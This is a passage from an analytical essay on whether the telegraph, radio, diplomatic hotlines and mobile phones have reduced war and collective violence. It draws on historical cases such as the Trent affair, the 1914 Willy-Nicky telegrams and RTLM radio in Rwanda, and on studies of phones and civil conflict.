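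Some of that correlation could exist because tolerant people seek out contact. In 2019 Elizabeth Levy Paluck, Seth Green and Donald Green therefore reviewed only the 27 studies they found that had assigned contact at random and measured its effects at least a day later. Contact still usually reduced prejudice, but it reduced racial and ethnic prejudice much less than other kinds, such as prejudice against disabled people. None of the studies measured racial or ethnic prejudice in adults over 25, the people who mostly decide whether countries fight.

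Salma Mousa ran one of the few experiments in a place that had just been at war. She organised football leagues in northern Iraq for Christians whom the Islamic State had driven from their homes. Randomly chosen teams received Muslim players, and the rest stayed all Christian. Christians with Muslim teammates became more willing to join a mixed team the next season, and six months later they were more likely to be training with Muslims. But they were not clearly more likely to visit a restaurant in Mosul, a mainly Muslim city, or to attend a mixed social event. The leagues met Allport's conditions for contact about as well as anyone could arrange, but had little visible effect on how the Christian men treated Muslims they did not know.

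Communication technology mostly provides a weaker form of contact than playing on a football team together. Learning about a person and dealing with them may have opposite effects on how much we like them. Nicholas Carr, in *Superbloom* (2025), a history of hopes for communication technology, draws on experiments by Michael Norton and colleagues in which people read lists of a stranger's traits. The more traits they read, the less they liked the stranger on average, because once they noticed one difference they began to see others. When Harry Reis and colleagues had strangers talk to each other, including in online chats, those who talked more liked each other more.

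These experiments moderately support the idea that phones and private messages help people like each other, but they are evidence against the idea that a stream of facts and opinions about foreigners makes people fond of them. They also measure liking between individuals with nothing at stake, which is very different from a dispute between two nations that claim the same province.

### What the new devices carried

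Thoreau attacked the third step in *Walden* (1854), while the telegraph was still new. He wrote that Americans were in a great hurry to build a line from Maine to Texas, but that the two states might have "nothing important to communicate". He expected a cable under the Atlantic to bring news that a princess had whooping cough. He was complaining about triviality more than war, and he was wrong about Maine and Texas, which were on opposite sides of the Civil War seven years later.

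The early networks gave most people almost no contact with foreigners. Marconi told Narodny that a word sent by Atlantic cable cost 25 cents in 1912, which was roughly an hour's pay for an American factory worker. Governments, newspapers and merchants could afford that, while ordinary readers learned about other nations from what editors chose to print. The internet made contact nearly free, but when Johan Ugander and colleagues mapped the friendships of 721 million Facebook users in 2011, 84% were between people in the same country. Facebook did record friendships between enemies, but they were a very small part of what its users did.

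The telegraph sometimes seemed to bring nations together, as its admirers hoped. In 1881, after an assassin shot President James Garfield, people in many countries followed his slow death through daily bulletins. Scientific American described the civilised world "gathered as one family around a common sick bed". The magazine conceded that this was a burst of feeling, but hoped that science would one day make it permanent. Nobody had to give anything up to mourn Garfield, so the episode is weak evidence of how those countries would behave in a dispute.

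The telegraph was also useful to anyone who wanted to coordinate violence or repression. Bektaş describes how the Ottoman sultan Abdülhamid II ran a telegraph office in his palace, where he received reports from spies and could order the dismissal or arrest of a distant governor almost at once. His opponents, the Young Turks, organised by telegraph too, and one of their leaders, Talat Pasha, had been a telegraph clerk. After they took power, Ottoman officials are believed to have sent secret orders for the deportation and killing of Armenians in 1915 as coded telegrams. In the same decades, nationalists in India and elsewhere used telegraphic news to build support for independence.

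Radio added the problem that one side could do all the talking. In *As I Please*, his column for the magazine Tribune, Orwell (1944) quoted a 1942 Italian broadcast that told listeners an egg in London cost five shillings and rice had vanished even from the black market. He wondered how many Italians believed it. Three weeks earlier, he had complained in the column that people kept repeating pre-1914 phrases about the aeroplane and the radio abolishing distance. He thought modern inventions had made nationalism stronger.

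Orwell had made a related argument against H. G. Wells, who predicted in 1901 that electric communication would dissolve "obsolescent particularism" and lead to a peaceful world state. In a 1941 essay, reproduced by Terebess Asia Online, Orwell mocked Wells for putting science, aeroplanes and internationalism on one side of history and war, nationalism and religion on the other, when Nazi Germany had both science and aeroplanes.

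By then, less famous writers also had such doubts. In 1944, after New Zealand's prime minister returned from a quick tour of the world by air, the New Zealand Listener editorial *One World* denied that fast travel or better communication had brought nations "any closer together than they were a hundred years ago".

### Why people kept predicting it

The obvious explanation is that those who predicted peace stood to profit from the technology. Promoters of the telegraph had to persuade investors to pay for cables that kept breaking, and it was easier to raise money for a cable that might end war than for one that carried cotton prices. The company behind the Atlantic cable hired William Howard Russell, a celebrated war reporter, to join and report on its 1865 attempt, which also failed. Newspapers sold instant news, so they also had a reason to praise it. Negroponte's laboratory had more than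 150 corporate sponsors, and he was a partner in a venture capital fund for new technologies. Facebook earned more as more people connected, whether or not they became more peaceful.

But many believers had nothing to gain financially. Bektaş gives the example of Edward Copleston, an English bishop who saw a demonstration of the telegraph in 1840 and could hardly sleep afterward because he was so sure it would change human affairs. Commercial interest is a better explanation for why the prediction was so heavily promoted than for why people believed it.

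Several scholars have traced this expectation to religion. James Carey, an American historian of communication, argued that the idea of communication as sending messages across space grew out of the Christian hope of spreading the gospel, so a faster way to send messages seemed holy in itself. Henry Field, a clergyman, fits this description. His book *The Story of the Atlantic Telegraph* celebrated a cable that his brother Cyrus had promoted. In two lines quoted on the blog Everything Is Miscellaneous, he calls an ocean cable "a living, fleshy bond" within the human family and describes it as a sea nymph born to be "the herald of peace".

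Armand Mattelart, a historian quoted by Common Dreams (2001), calls the belief that new means of communication will bring peace an "ideology of redemption through networks". He traces it to the French Revolution, when promoters of a visual telegraph said it would revive democracy. Phil Agre writes in *The Dynamics of Policy in a Networked World* that nobody knows at first what a new technology will do, and that people fill this "imaginative vacuum" with old images of peace and perfection.

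Some of those who predicted peace through communication meant peace on their own terms, much as Thomson's telegraph line was supposed to reconcile Ireland to rule from London. In *When Old Technologies Were New* (1988), Carolyn Marvin observes that the Victorian experts and journalists she studied rarely imagined having to learn a foreigner's language or customs. They expected the foreigner to become like them. An article of about 1858 in the Walt Whitman Archive predicts that the cable will unite England and America "in heart and feeling", and describes them as the only nations faithful to the cause of freedom. John Pender, whose companies laid much of the British Empire's cable, said in 1887 that submarine telegraphy had nearly made the world "one common country", just after explaining that cables were to be found wherever the British flag flew.

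The belief that new means of communication would bring peace survived so many failures partly because each device differed from the last, so its supporters could blame the old device and keep the theory. Elon University's collection of early predictions about the internet includes an example from 1995, when Todd Lappin reminded readers of Wired magazine that radio had once inspired the same excitement. Radio began as a medium in which amateurs talked to each other, but advertisers and broadcasters then took it over. Lappin concluded that radio had perhaps been the wrong technology, and that the internet might well be the right one.

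Standage has a simpler explanation, which is that human nature does not change when technology does, and some people will always see only the good in an invention. This is true, but it would explain predictions of free energy or the end of disease equally well, so it does not show why people expected peace in particular.

The prediction of peace may also have been less common than histories of it suggest, because a historian looking for hopes of world peace will find them and has little reason to count other predictions. In *Forecasting the Internet*, Book and Frontani collected 244 predictions published in American newspapers, magazines and one influential book between 1993 and 1995. A smaller, more democratic world was one of nine themes, but their discussion of it fills about one page, compared with six or seven for the economy. Most people who wrote about the early internet seem to have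 been thinking about shopping, schools and copyright.

### What the failed predictions leave open

The wars after 1858 refute Briggs and Maverick's claim that the telegraph would end war, but they don't show that it had no effect, or a bad one, because other causes of war were changing at the same time. Armies grew much larger, railways could carry them to a frontier within days, and nationalism spread.

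Suppose the telegraph made each dispute between states 20% less likely to end in war, while empires expanded and the number of disputes rose by half. The number of wars would rise by 20% (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2), and the telegraph would seem to have failed, although without it the rise would have been 50%. But if the telegraph caused some of the new disputes, by helping governments run distant empires or by carrying insults faster, it would deserve part of the blame for the increase. The historical record of wars would look the same in both cases. Bektaş, who has read many of these predictions, says it is "not easy to tell" whether the telegraph sped up the wars of the period or delayed them.

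The blog post on Everything Is Miscellaneous defends the optimists in another way. The post agrees that they were "comically wrong", but argues that people who will never agree can live together only if they keep talking, which it calls a noisy peace. On this view, communication is necessary for peace but far from sufficient. That may be right about people who live side by side, but states that barely communicated have often left each other alone for centuries, usually because they had nothing to dispute.

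The optimists have a better argument in the routine cooperation that the networks required. For telegraph lines to cross frontiers, governments had to agree on tariffs, codes and technical standards, and in 1865 twenty European states founded the International Telegraph Union for this purpose. The union still exists as a United Nations agency, but its members fought each other in two world wars.

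If better communication prevents wars, the effect should be easiest to find where Carlisle expected it, between two governments close to war that could for the first time send each other a full explanation before fighting began.

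## Did faster communication help governments avoid war?

The United States went to war with Britain in June 1812 without knowing that Britain had just given in to one of its main demands. On 16 June the British government announced that it would suspend its restrictions on American trade with Europe. The American Senate voted for war the next day by 19 votes to 13, so three senators changing sides would have blocked it. With a telegraph cable, senators could have read the news before voting. But when the news arrived by ship weeks later, President James Madison kept fighting, partly because Britain still seized sailors from American ships for its navy. Slow communication also led to deaths at the end of the war. About 300 British soldiers died attacking New Orleans in January 1815, two weeks after negotiators in Ghent had signed a peace treaty.

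### The Trent affair

Half a century later, slow messages may have prevented a war between the same two countries. On 8 November 1861, during the American Civil War, Captain Charles Wilkes of the Union navy stopped the British mail steamer Trent near Cuba and seized two Confederate envoys. The Atlantic cable of 1858 had failed three years earlier, so the news reached London only in late November. Britain sent more than 11,000 soldiers to Canada, while Northerners celebrated Wilkes.

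On 30 November the British cabinet drafted a demand for the envoys' release and an apology. Prince Albert softened it so that President Lincoln could say Wilkes had acted without orders. Lord Lyons, the British envoy in Washington, raised the demand informally on 19 December and delivered it formally on the 23rd, giving the United States seven days to answer. Lincoln's cabinet agreed to release the men on 26 December, almost seven weeks after their capture.

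Rakestraw, in *The Trent Affair*, calls the delay in messages between London and Washington critical to preventing war. Foreman, in *Postal Pitfalls, From Beacons to Emails*, thinks nothing would have slowed the angry exchange between the two capitals if the transatlantic cable had been working.

Some people at the time drew the opposite lesson. Cyrus Field, who was trying to finance a new cable, told Secretary of State William Seward that a few short messages would have explained everything. Field had an obvious interest in saying so, but events gave his claim some support. On the day the British cabinet drafted its demand, Seward was writing to London that Wilkes had acted on his own. His letter did not arrive until 17 December, and in the meantime British ministers were preparing for war without knowing whether Washington had ordered the seizure.

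A cable would therefore have calmed London sooner, but it would also have brought the British demand to Washington while the North was still celebrating. By late December, Lincoln's ministers had had time to realise that war with Britain would probably make the Confederacy independent. According to the U.S. State Department's *The Trent Affair*, American bond prices were also falling, which threatened funding for the Civil War. The British had become less eager for war too, partly because Prince Albert had died and partly because Canada's defences were weak. The delay probably helped, but fighting Britain would have been so damaging to the Union that Lincoln might well have given way without the delay.

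### Control, haste and garbled text

The Trent affair is one of three main cases in *Under the Wire* (Nickles, 2003), a study of how the telegraph changed diplomacy. The others are the crisis of 1812 and the Zimmermann telegram of 1917. Nickles uses all three to examine central control over envoys, the pressure to answer quickly, and the telegraph's faults.

Before the telegraph, ambassadors often had to settle matters on their own because instructions took weeks. The telegraph let foreign ministries send orders daily. Sir Horace Rumbold, a British ambassador in Vienna, complained of colleagues who were "content to be at the end of the wire", according to TheArticle's *How telegraphy reshaped international politics*. In 1861 London had let Lyons choose when and how to deliver its demand, and he used that freedom to give Seward extra time. With a cable, ministers could easily have made those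 choices for him. But Nickles concluded that the telegraph did not always deprive diplomats of their independence, according to Publishers Weekly's *Under the Wire* (2003).

Faster communication also led governments to expect quick replies. Edmund Hammond, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, complained that the telegraph tempted people to "answer off-hand points which had much better be considered". Newspapers now reported disputes while they were still going on, so governments had to negotiate in front of an excited public. Nickles argues that this often made crises more dangerous.

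The Fashoda crisis of 1898 fits his argument. A French officer, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, had occupied a fort on the Nile that Britain wanted, but he had no telegraph. The British general Herbert Kitchener had one, and reported that Marchand was short of ammunition and eager to leave. Neither claim was true, but Paris had only Kitchener's account and ordered Marchand to withdraw. The article suggests that daily telegrams from a defiant Marchand would have made that order politically impossible. Britain's much stronger navy is a simpler explanation for the withdrawal, though the silence from Fashoda must have made it easier for France to back down.

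The telegraph was also expensive and unreliable. Steury (2004), in *Under the Wire*, a review of Nickles's book, reports that Seward's first coded telegram to France in 1866 cost $19,540.50. As late as July 1914, an American consular official in Budapest sent his warning of war by letter to save money, and it reached Washington on 27 July, one day before the war began.

Errors could matter even more. In June 1870 a clerk got a date wrong in a coded telegram to Madrid about a secret plan to put a Prussian prince on the Spanish throne. The Spanish parliament therefore went home before it could vote, the plan leaked, and France protested. The Prussian chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, then shortened a telegram from his king so that it read like an insult to France, and published it. France declared war within a week. But Bismarck had first asked his generals whether the army was ready, so fast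 communication hardly rushed him into the decision.

Governments could also read each other's telegrams. In January 1917 the German foreign minister, Arthur Zimmermann, offered Mexico an alliance and the return of Texas, New Mexico and Arizona if the United States entered the First World War. He sent the offer through a diplomatic channel that Washington had lent Germany for peace negotiations. The message travelled over British-controlled cables, and British codebreakers read it and passed it to the Americans. Newspapers published it on 1 March, and the United States declared war five weeks later. German submarine attacks would probably have brought the Americans into the war anyway, but the telegram gave them accurate information about Germany's intentions and made them more willing to fight.

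### The July crisis of 1914

In the last days before the First World War, the German emperor Wilhelm II and the Russian tsar Nicholas II telegraphed each other directly. They were relatives who wrote in English and signed themselves "Willy" and "Nicky". *Cousins on the Brink* (Žukas, 2026) follows their exchange day by day.

Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July 1914, more than three weeks after a Bosnian Serb shot the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Serbia accepted almost all of it. When Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany read the Serbian reply on the morning of 28 July, he decided that Austria no longer had a reason for war and proposed that its army halt at Belgrade. His chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, passed on only part of the message to Vienna. Austria declared war on Serbia that day.

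The first two telegrams crossed during the night. At 1 a.m. on 29 July, Nicholas begged Wilhelm to restrain Austria and warned that he would soon be "overwhelmed by the pressure forced upon me" (reprinted in RealClearHistory, *Tzar Nicholas II Begs Kaiser to Avoid War*, 2017). Forty-five minutes later, Wilhelm sent a telegram that the chancellor had drafted, in which he promised to urge Austria towards an agreement.

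Under pressure from his generals, Nicholas then ordered general mobilisation. That evening Wilhelm warned him by telegram that Russian military action would endanger German mediation. Within 20 minutes of receiving the telegram, Nicholas cancelled the order and mobilised only against Austria.

Nicholas's next message, early on 30 July, made things worse. He explained that Russia had decided on its current military measures five days before. Wilhelm, who believed he had been mediating sincerely, was angry to learn that Russia had such a head start. He replied that the decision for peace or war now rested on Nicholas alone. The same day the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Sazonov, persuaded the tsar to order general mobilisation after all.

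On 31 July Tsar Nicholas II wrote to Kaiser Wilhelm II that it was technically impossible to stop Russia's military preparations, but promised that his troops would not act while talks continued. Germany gave Russia until the next day to cancel its mobilisation. Russia did not, and Germany declared war on 1 August, while the two men were still exchanging telegrams.

Historians long argued about whether the telegrams were sincere. Fritz Fischer, who in the 1960s put the main blame for the war on Germany, called Wilhelm's efforts theatre meant to make Russia look like the aggressor. Žukas finds that most recent historians have moved away from this view, though Gordon Martel still holds something close to it. Christopher Clark stresses that officials on both sides shaped the messages, which could delay decisions but not change what either state wanted. Gerd Krumeich reads Wilhelm's first telegram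 as a sign that Germany was briefly reconsidering its unconditional support for Austria. Žukas concludes that the exchange mattered mainly because it delayed Russian mobilisation by about a day.

#### Did speed cause the war or fail to prevent it?

It is much easier to argue that the telegraph failed to prevent the First World War than that it caused it. Nickles, whom Žukas cites, argues that the flood of telegrams hindered clear decisions and raised tension. The French ambassador to Russia wrote in his diary on 27 July 1914 that the telegrams and calls had left his head spinning. But Steury argues that speed "certainly was not the issue", because Austria took more than three weeks to send its ultimatum. The governments had time to think in early July, and Austria and Germany used it to prepare for a war against Serbia.

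Steury's argument is weaker for the last week, when decisions came within hours of each other. Even then, the deadlines came mostly from railways and mobilisation plans, since each general staff feared that the enemy's army would be ready first. Slower messages would not have changed how quickly trains could move troops. If Wilhelm's telegram of 29 July had taken two weeks, as a letter did in 1861, Nicholas would not have cancelled his order that evening. Newspapers did not force the decision either. Historians generally regard the press's influence on the decisions of July and August as indirect, according to 1914-1918-online's *The Media's Responsibility for Crises and Conflicts in the Age of Imperialism* (2016).

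There is very strong evidence that faster communication failed to prevent the First World War. Tsar Nicholas II and Kaiser Wilhelm II sent each other ten telegrams in four days, and each asked for something the other could not or would not give. Nicholas wanted Wilhelm to restrain Austria, and Wilhelm wanted Nicholas to stop mobilising, which would have left Russia exposed if mediation failed. Neither could rely on the other's promises, because nobody could enforce them. Britain might have done more good by telling Germany early that it would fight, but the telegraph was no help while the British government was undecided. Its foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, hesitated, and his first explicit warning reached Berlin only on 29 July.

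### The Moscow–Washington hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a Soviet letter suggesting a way out reached the American embassy in Moscow at 9:42 a.m. Washington time but didn't reach the State Department until after 9 p.m., according to Pulse's *The hotlines between governments in times of crisis*. The economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin had proposed a direct link between the two leaders in 1958, but negotiations had stalled. Negotiations sped up after the crisis, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963.

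The hotline was a teletype, a machine that sends and prints typed text, not the red telephone shown in films. Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, explain that the designers rejected a telephone because leaders might lose their temper, phrase something badly or be mistranslated. Written messages gave them time to think, as the missing cable had done for Lincoln's cabinet. The two governments added a satellite circuit in 1971, image transmission in 1984, and later email and chat.

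The leaders first used the line during the Six-Day War of June 1967, between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Soviet Premier Alexei Kosygin and President Lyndon Johnson exchanged 19 messages between 5 and 10 June, each under 500 words. Neither leader had used the line during the previous three weeks, while the crisis grew and the Soviet Union gave Egypt false reports of an Israeli troop build-up.

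The Moscow–Washington hotline had its clearest benefit on 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, after Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, off the Egyptian coast. President Johnson used it to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading towards the area were going to help the ship. Without that message, the Soviet navy might have thought the United States was joining the war.

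Two days later Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance into Syria. Johnson moved American warships closer to the Syrian coast. Israel halted that day, and according to an article on History News Network, it did so because of the Soviet threat. If so, the hotline helped end the fighting by carrying a threat that could also have started a much larger war.

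Johnson later told Kosygin that their messages had eased the situation. Simon and Simon are more sceptical. They argue that the hotline is a poor channel for negotiation, because messages can arrive faster than diplomats can gather the facts a leader needs to answer them. They count 11 known Cold War episodes in which either side used it, but scholars can easily read the messages from only one. None of these episodes led to war between the two countries, but neither did any of their crises before the hotline opened in 1963.

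Researchers also disagree about what hotlines are for. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments increasingly value them for prestige rather than for use in a crisis. Miller (2021), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, accepts that states can use them to make threats but calls them "an insurance policy worth having". Miller's argument is stronger because a hotline costs very little and would need to prevent only one war to justify the expense.

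### Crisis lines in 2025 and 2026

The hotlines between Russia and the West survived the war in Ukraine. Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov said in June 2026 that the Moscow-Washington lines still worked, according to Life.ru's *Горячие линии работают* (2026). His colleague Alexander Grushko had said in February that military hotlines with NATO were also still in place. Kommersant's *Кушнер назвал необходимыми горячие линии между Россией и НАТО* (2026) reports that Jared Kushner, an American presidential envoy, nevertheless called in November for emergency lines between Russia, NATO and Europe that nobody could cut off after the war.

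India and Pakistan are the most recent nuclear powers to use a hotline while at war with each other. On 10 May 2025, after four days of strikes, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop firing that afternoon. The hotline had not prevented the fighting, and the two governments disagree about how much American pressure helped to end it.

A line can also fail when the two sides most need it. North Korea has repeatedly stopped answering South Korean calls when tensions rose. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) warns that new technologies also threaten crisis communications between nuclear powers. Fast communication is of little use if leaders suspect that the messages are fake.

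### When a direct line helps

A direct line is most useful when one side has misread something and can soon check the correction. Suppose Soviet officers in 1967 saw a 10% chance that the American aircraft were coming to attack Egypt. If an attacker would always have sent the same reassuring message, it should not have changed their estimate. But Soviet ships could watch where the aircraft went, so a lie risked exposure within the hour. If that risk meant an attacker would have sent the message only half the time, the estimate should have fallen to about 5% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). Johnson could not quickly check Kosygin's general assurances of peace in May.

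Leaders who communicate directly must also be able to keep their promises. Nicholas asked Wilhelm to restrain Austria, and Kosygin asked Johnson to restrain Israel, but neither Wilhelm nor Johnson fully controlled his ally. Even if a hotline prevents two patrons from misunderstanding each other, their allies may go on fighting.

Simon and Simon, in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, argue that leaders who distrust each other can still trust a particular message for a short time if they keep the line private, use it exclusively and agree that they are in a crisis. Such trust is easy to damage. In a later article on Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev, Simon and Simon (2024) argue that the unwritten rules between leaders erode when leaders repeatedly break them.

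Privacy matters partly because leaders can back down more easily without an audience. The public did not know about Kosygin's threat of 10 June while the fighting lasted, so Johnson could respond by moving ships without having to satisfy angry voters.

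## Have radio, phones and social media made societies more or less violent?

Unlike a hotline between two leaders, radio, phones and social media reach millions of people. Researchers mostly compare villages or districts with and without them, so nearly all of the evidence is about collective violence inside countries, not wars between states.

Researchers distinguish one-way media such as radio and television, which broadcast from a central source to an audience, from mostly two-way media such as phones and the internet, on which users exchange messages. Social media are a mixture, because any user can also broadcast. The effect of a one-way medium depends heavily on who controls it, and in Rwanda in 1994 the people who controlled the most popular radio station wanted a genocide.

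### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, Hutu extremists who had taken over the Rwandan government led a campaign that killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. Militias probably did most of the killing, but hundreds of thousands of civilians joined in, often against people from their own village. The station Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM) called Tutsis cockroaches and urged listeners to exterminate them. Its presenters sometimes announced where to find particular people. An international court later convicted its founders.

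Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used Rwanda's hills to estimate how much of the violence the radio station RTLM caused. RTLM had a strong transmitter on a mountain in the north-west and a weak one in the capital, and hills could block the signal. He calculated what share of each of 1,065 villages could receive the station, then compared villages within the same commune (a small district), allowing for altitude and distance from the transmitter. He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 77,000 for organised violence, mainly by militias, and about 432,000 for individual violence.

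Participation was 12 to 13% higher for each additional 23 percentage points or so of radio coverage (one standard deviation). The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarises research, puts the effect of full coverage at up to 69%. Few villages had close to full coverage, so the national effect was smaller. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or 10% of the total, to the station. About 22,000 of them took part in militia violence, most of them because neighbouring villages had reception. Perhaps listeners from those villages came to recruit them. Reception of another station, which did not call for killing, had no effect.

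The broadcasts could have led people to kill without making them hate Tutsis more. Listeners learned that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that it might treat anyone who refused as an accomplice of the enemy. This threat was credible because militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide.

Danning objects in *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018) that a village with a signal may have had few listeners. Only about a third of households owned a radio, and in the median village the signal covered a tenth of the area. Danning also found that including radio reception in Yanagizawa-Drott's model did not improve its predictions of participation in villages left out of the calculation. In *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007), Scott Straus had already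 rejected the idea that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide, although he thought it had some influence in particular circumstances. He based this conclusion on interviews with perpetrators and on the timing and content of the broadcasts.

In the most recent of these studies, *How Radio Affects Violent Conflict* (2024), Nyseth Nzitatira, Billing and Edgerton made new estimates of RTLM's coverage and used what they consider better measures of participation. Killing was more likely to begin immediately in areas with coverage, but the study found no significant association between coverage and how many people took part.

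If they are right, the station mainly changed when people began to kill. That could still have caused many deaths. The genocide ended only when Tutsi-led rebels defeated the government in July, so an earlier start gave the killers more time and the victims less chance to escape. A count of perpetrators would not show these extra deaths. RTLM may also have had nationwide effects, for example by coordinating politicians and militia leaders, which no comparison between villages could detect. The 10% figure is therefore very uncertain in both directions, but if it is correct, about 90% of the perpetrators would have taken part without the station.

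### Serbian radio in Croatia

Many people who predicted that communication would bring peace thought nations would like each other better once they could listen to each other. *Cross-border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2012) tested a similar idea in eastern Croatia, which Serbian forces had occupied during the war of 1991 to 1995. Serbian public radio is meant for Serbs, but its signal crosses the border, and Croats can understand it easily.

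The researchers took an ordinary radio receiver to 139 Croatian villages to test whether it picked up Serbian stations. They also calculated signal strength for 417 villages within 75 kilometres of the border. In a street survey, 78% of the Croats who said they could receive Serbian radio listened at least occasionally, some of them for singers they remembered from Yugoslav times.

Croatian villages that could receive Serbian radio gave more votes to extreme nationalist parties in the 2007 election and were more likely to have anti-Serb graffiti in the centre. Hungarian radio, which very few Croats understand, had no such effect. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that Serbian radio changed the votes of 3 to 4% of the people exposed to it.

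They also ran an experiment with 80 Croatian students. Some heard only Croatian radio, some heard Croatian and Serbian public radio, and the rest heard Croatian radio and a more neutral private Serbian station. Both groups that heard Serbian radio became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian radio, and Serbian public radio had the larger effect. Their attitudes to Bosnians and Hungarians did not change.

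The Croats overheard how Serbian public radio talked about Croats, and they liked Serbs less as a result. This was not propaganda in the usual sense, because the broadcasters were not talking to them. The finding is good evidence against the assumption that knowing more about their neighbours makes people friendlier, but it concerns votes, graffiti and attitudes, not violence, and Croatia and Serbia have not gone back to war.

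### A radio drama about reconciliation

Ten years after the genocide, the organisation LaBenevolencija produced a Rwandan radio soap opera, *New Dawn*, to promote reconciliation. In it, two fictional communities come into conflict over land and government favours. The communities stand in for Hutus and Tutsis, because the authorities would have censored any direct mention of either group. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace.

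In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck tested the effects of *New Dawn*, a radio drama about reconciliation, in a randomised experiment with roughly 500 Rwandans in about a dozen communities. For a year, some communities listened to *New Dawn* and the others to a soap opera about health. *New Dawn* did little to change listeners' personal beliefs about prejudice and violence, but it changed their view of what other Rwandans did and approved of in areas such as marriage across group lines, trust and open disagreement.

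The drama also changed behaviour. It was meant to discourage blind obedience, and Paluck and Green studied whether it did. At the end of the year, the researchers gave each community a stereo and watched how people decided who should look after it. Groups that had heard the health programme tended to hand the stereo to a local official, while those that had heard *New Dawn* were more likely to argue about it and decide to share control.

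People may have followed RTLM for a similar reason. Its listeners also heard what others were doing and what the authorities would accept, and such information can change behaviour faster than arguments about whether Tutsis are good or bad. However, Paluck's experiment did not measure violence, and it covered so few communities that differences between them unrelated to the drama could have affected the results.

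Paluck later tested a similar drama in eastern Congo. In some areas, a talk show followed each episode and encouraged listeners to discuss it. Those listeners discussed it more, but they became less tolerant and less willing to help people they disliked. Talking seems to have reminded them of their grievances.

### Mobile phones in Africa and Iraq

Mobile phones may have reduced killings in the American drug trade, but research on civil conflict has mostly examined how they help people organise. Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and compared phone coverage with records of organised violence in 2008. Squares with coverage were significantly more likely to have violent conflict, after allowing for differences in population, wealth and other factors. Pierskalla and Hollenbach argued that phones help rebels recruit members, plan attacks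 and check that nobody shirks.

Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann found the opposite in Iraq, where insurgents carried out fewer attacks after phone coverage expanded. They used the locations of new phone towers and American military records of attacks on Iraqi and coalition forces between 2004 and 2009. They argue that attacks fell because residents could now report insurgents by phone without being seen talking to soldiers, and because the army could listen to insurgents' calls.

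Weidmann argues in *Communication, technology, and political conflict* (2015) that both explanations can be true. Phones help rebels coordinate and help civilians inform on them, so the net effect depends on which side gains more. American forces in Iraq had the money and equipment to track calls and act on tips within hours, which few African governments could do in remote areas.

The Taliban did not treat phones consistently. *From cell phones to conflict?* (Dafoe and Lyall, 2015) describes how some local commanders in Afghanistan destroyed phone towers, others let them operate by day if the companies switched them off at night, and some took money to leave them alone. The Taliban also used the network to send text messages about civilians killed by foreign troops. If phones clearly helped one side everywhere, the Taliban would probably have settled on a single policy.

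### Do phones cause violence or help people report it?

Dafoe and Lyall offer a simpler explanation for the different findings in Africa and Iraq. The African studies counted violence mainly from news reports, and journalists are more likely to hear about an attack if witnesses have phones. The Iraqi study used military records, which depend much less on witnesses contacting the press.

Suppose two districts each have 100 deadly attacks a year. Journalists learn of 20 in the district without phone coverage and 40 in the district with it. A researcher who relies on news reports will conclude that violence doubles where there are phones, although the districts are equally violent.

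Weidmann checked this in Afghanistan, where he could compare news reports with American military records of the same war. News reports covered only about 30% of deadly insurgent attacks. When he applied Pierskalla and Hollenbach's method to both sources, phone coverage was again associated with more violence in the news reports, but had no association with violence in the military records.

He then returned to the African data and looked at more severe events, which journalists are likely to hear about with or without phones. The association weakened as the number of deaths rose, and almost disappeared for the deadliest conflicts. This is what one would expect if much of the apparent effect came from reporting. Some of the effect could still be real, since phones might help small groups organise small attacks without helping them fight large battles.

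Phones do seem to help people organise protests. Lightning damages phone equipment, so coverage spread more slowly in the parts of Africa where lightning is frequent. Marco Manacorda and Andrea Tesei compared these areas with others and found that when economies shrank, places with more coverage had more protests. Surveys that asked people whether they had taken part in protests gave similar results, so the finding does not depend only on what journalists reported. But many protests are peaceful, so more protests do not necessarily mean more violence.

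Global trends are also hard to reconcile with a large effect of phones on violence. When Dafoe and Lyall wrote in 2015, violent and non-violent campaigns against governments appeared to have become less common since the 1980s, even though phones had spread almost everywhere by then. The number of armed conflicts has since risen to a record, but phones spread during both the earlier decline and the rise.

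### The broadcast peace

Two studies compare older and newer media directly. Camber Warren, in *Explosive Connections?* (2015), used household surveys from 24 African states to estimate where people had access to radio and phones, and compared this with the locations of violent events. Areas with more access to radio had less collective violence, while areas with more phone coverage had more, especially where few people had access to radio.

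Warren's explanation is the cost of reaching an audience. A radio station is expensive and reaches everyone at once, so it is best suited to messages that many people will accept, such as appeals to national unity. A phone message costs almost nothing and can be sent just to people who already share a grievance, so phones make it easier to spread divisive messages.

Bharati, Jetter and Malik (2022), in *Types of Communications Technology and Civil Conflict*, found a similar pattern in up to 189 countries. They counted a country as having a civil conflict in any year when fighting between the government and an armed opponent killed at least 25 people. The table shows the share of years with conflict and how much the chance of conflict changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each technology. The estimates control for income, population, limits on the ruler's power, permanent differences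 between countries and changes that affected all countries at once.

| Technology | Years with civil conflict | Change in the chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | 15.4% | −6.3 percentage points |
| Television | 15.0% | −2.4 percentage points |
| Mobile phones | 13.5% | +2.3 percentage points |
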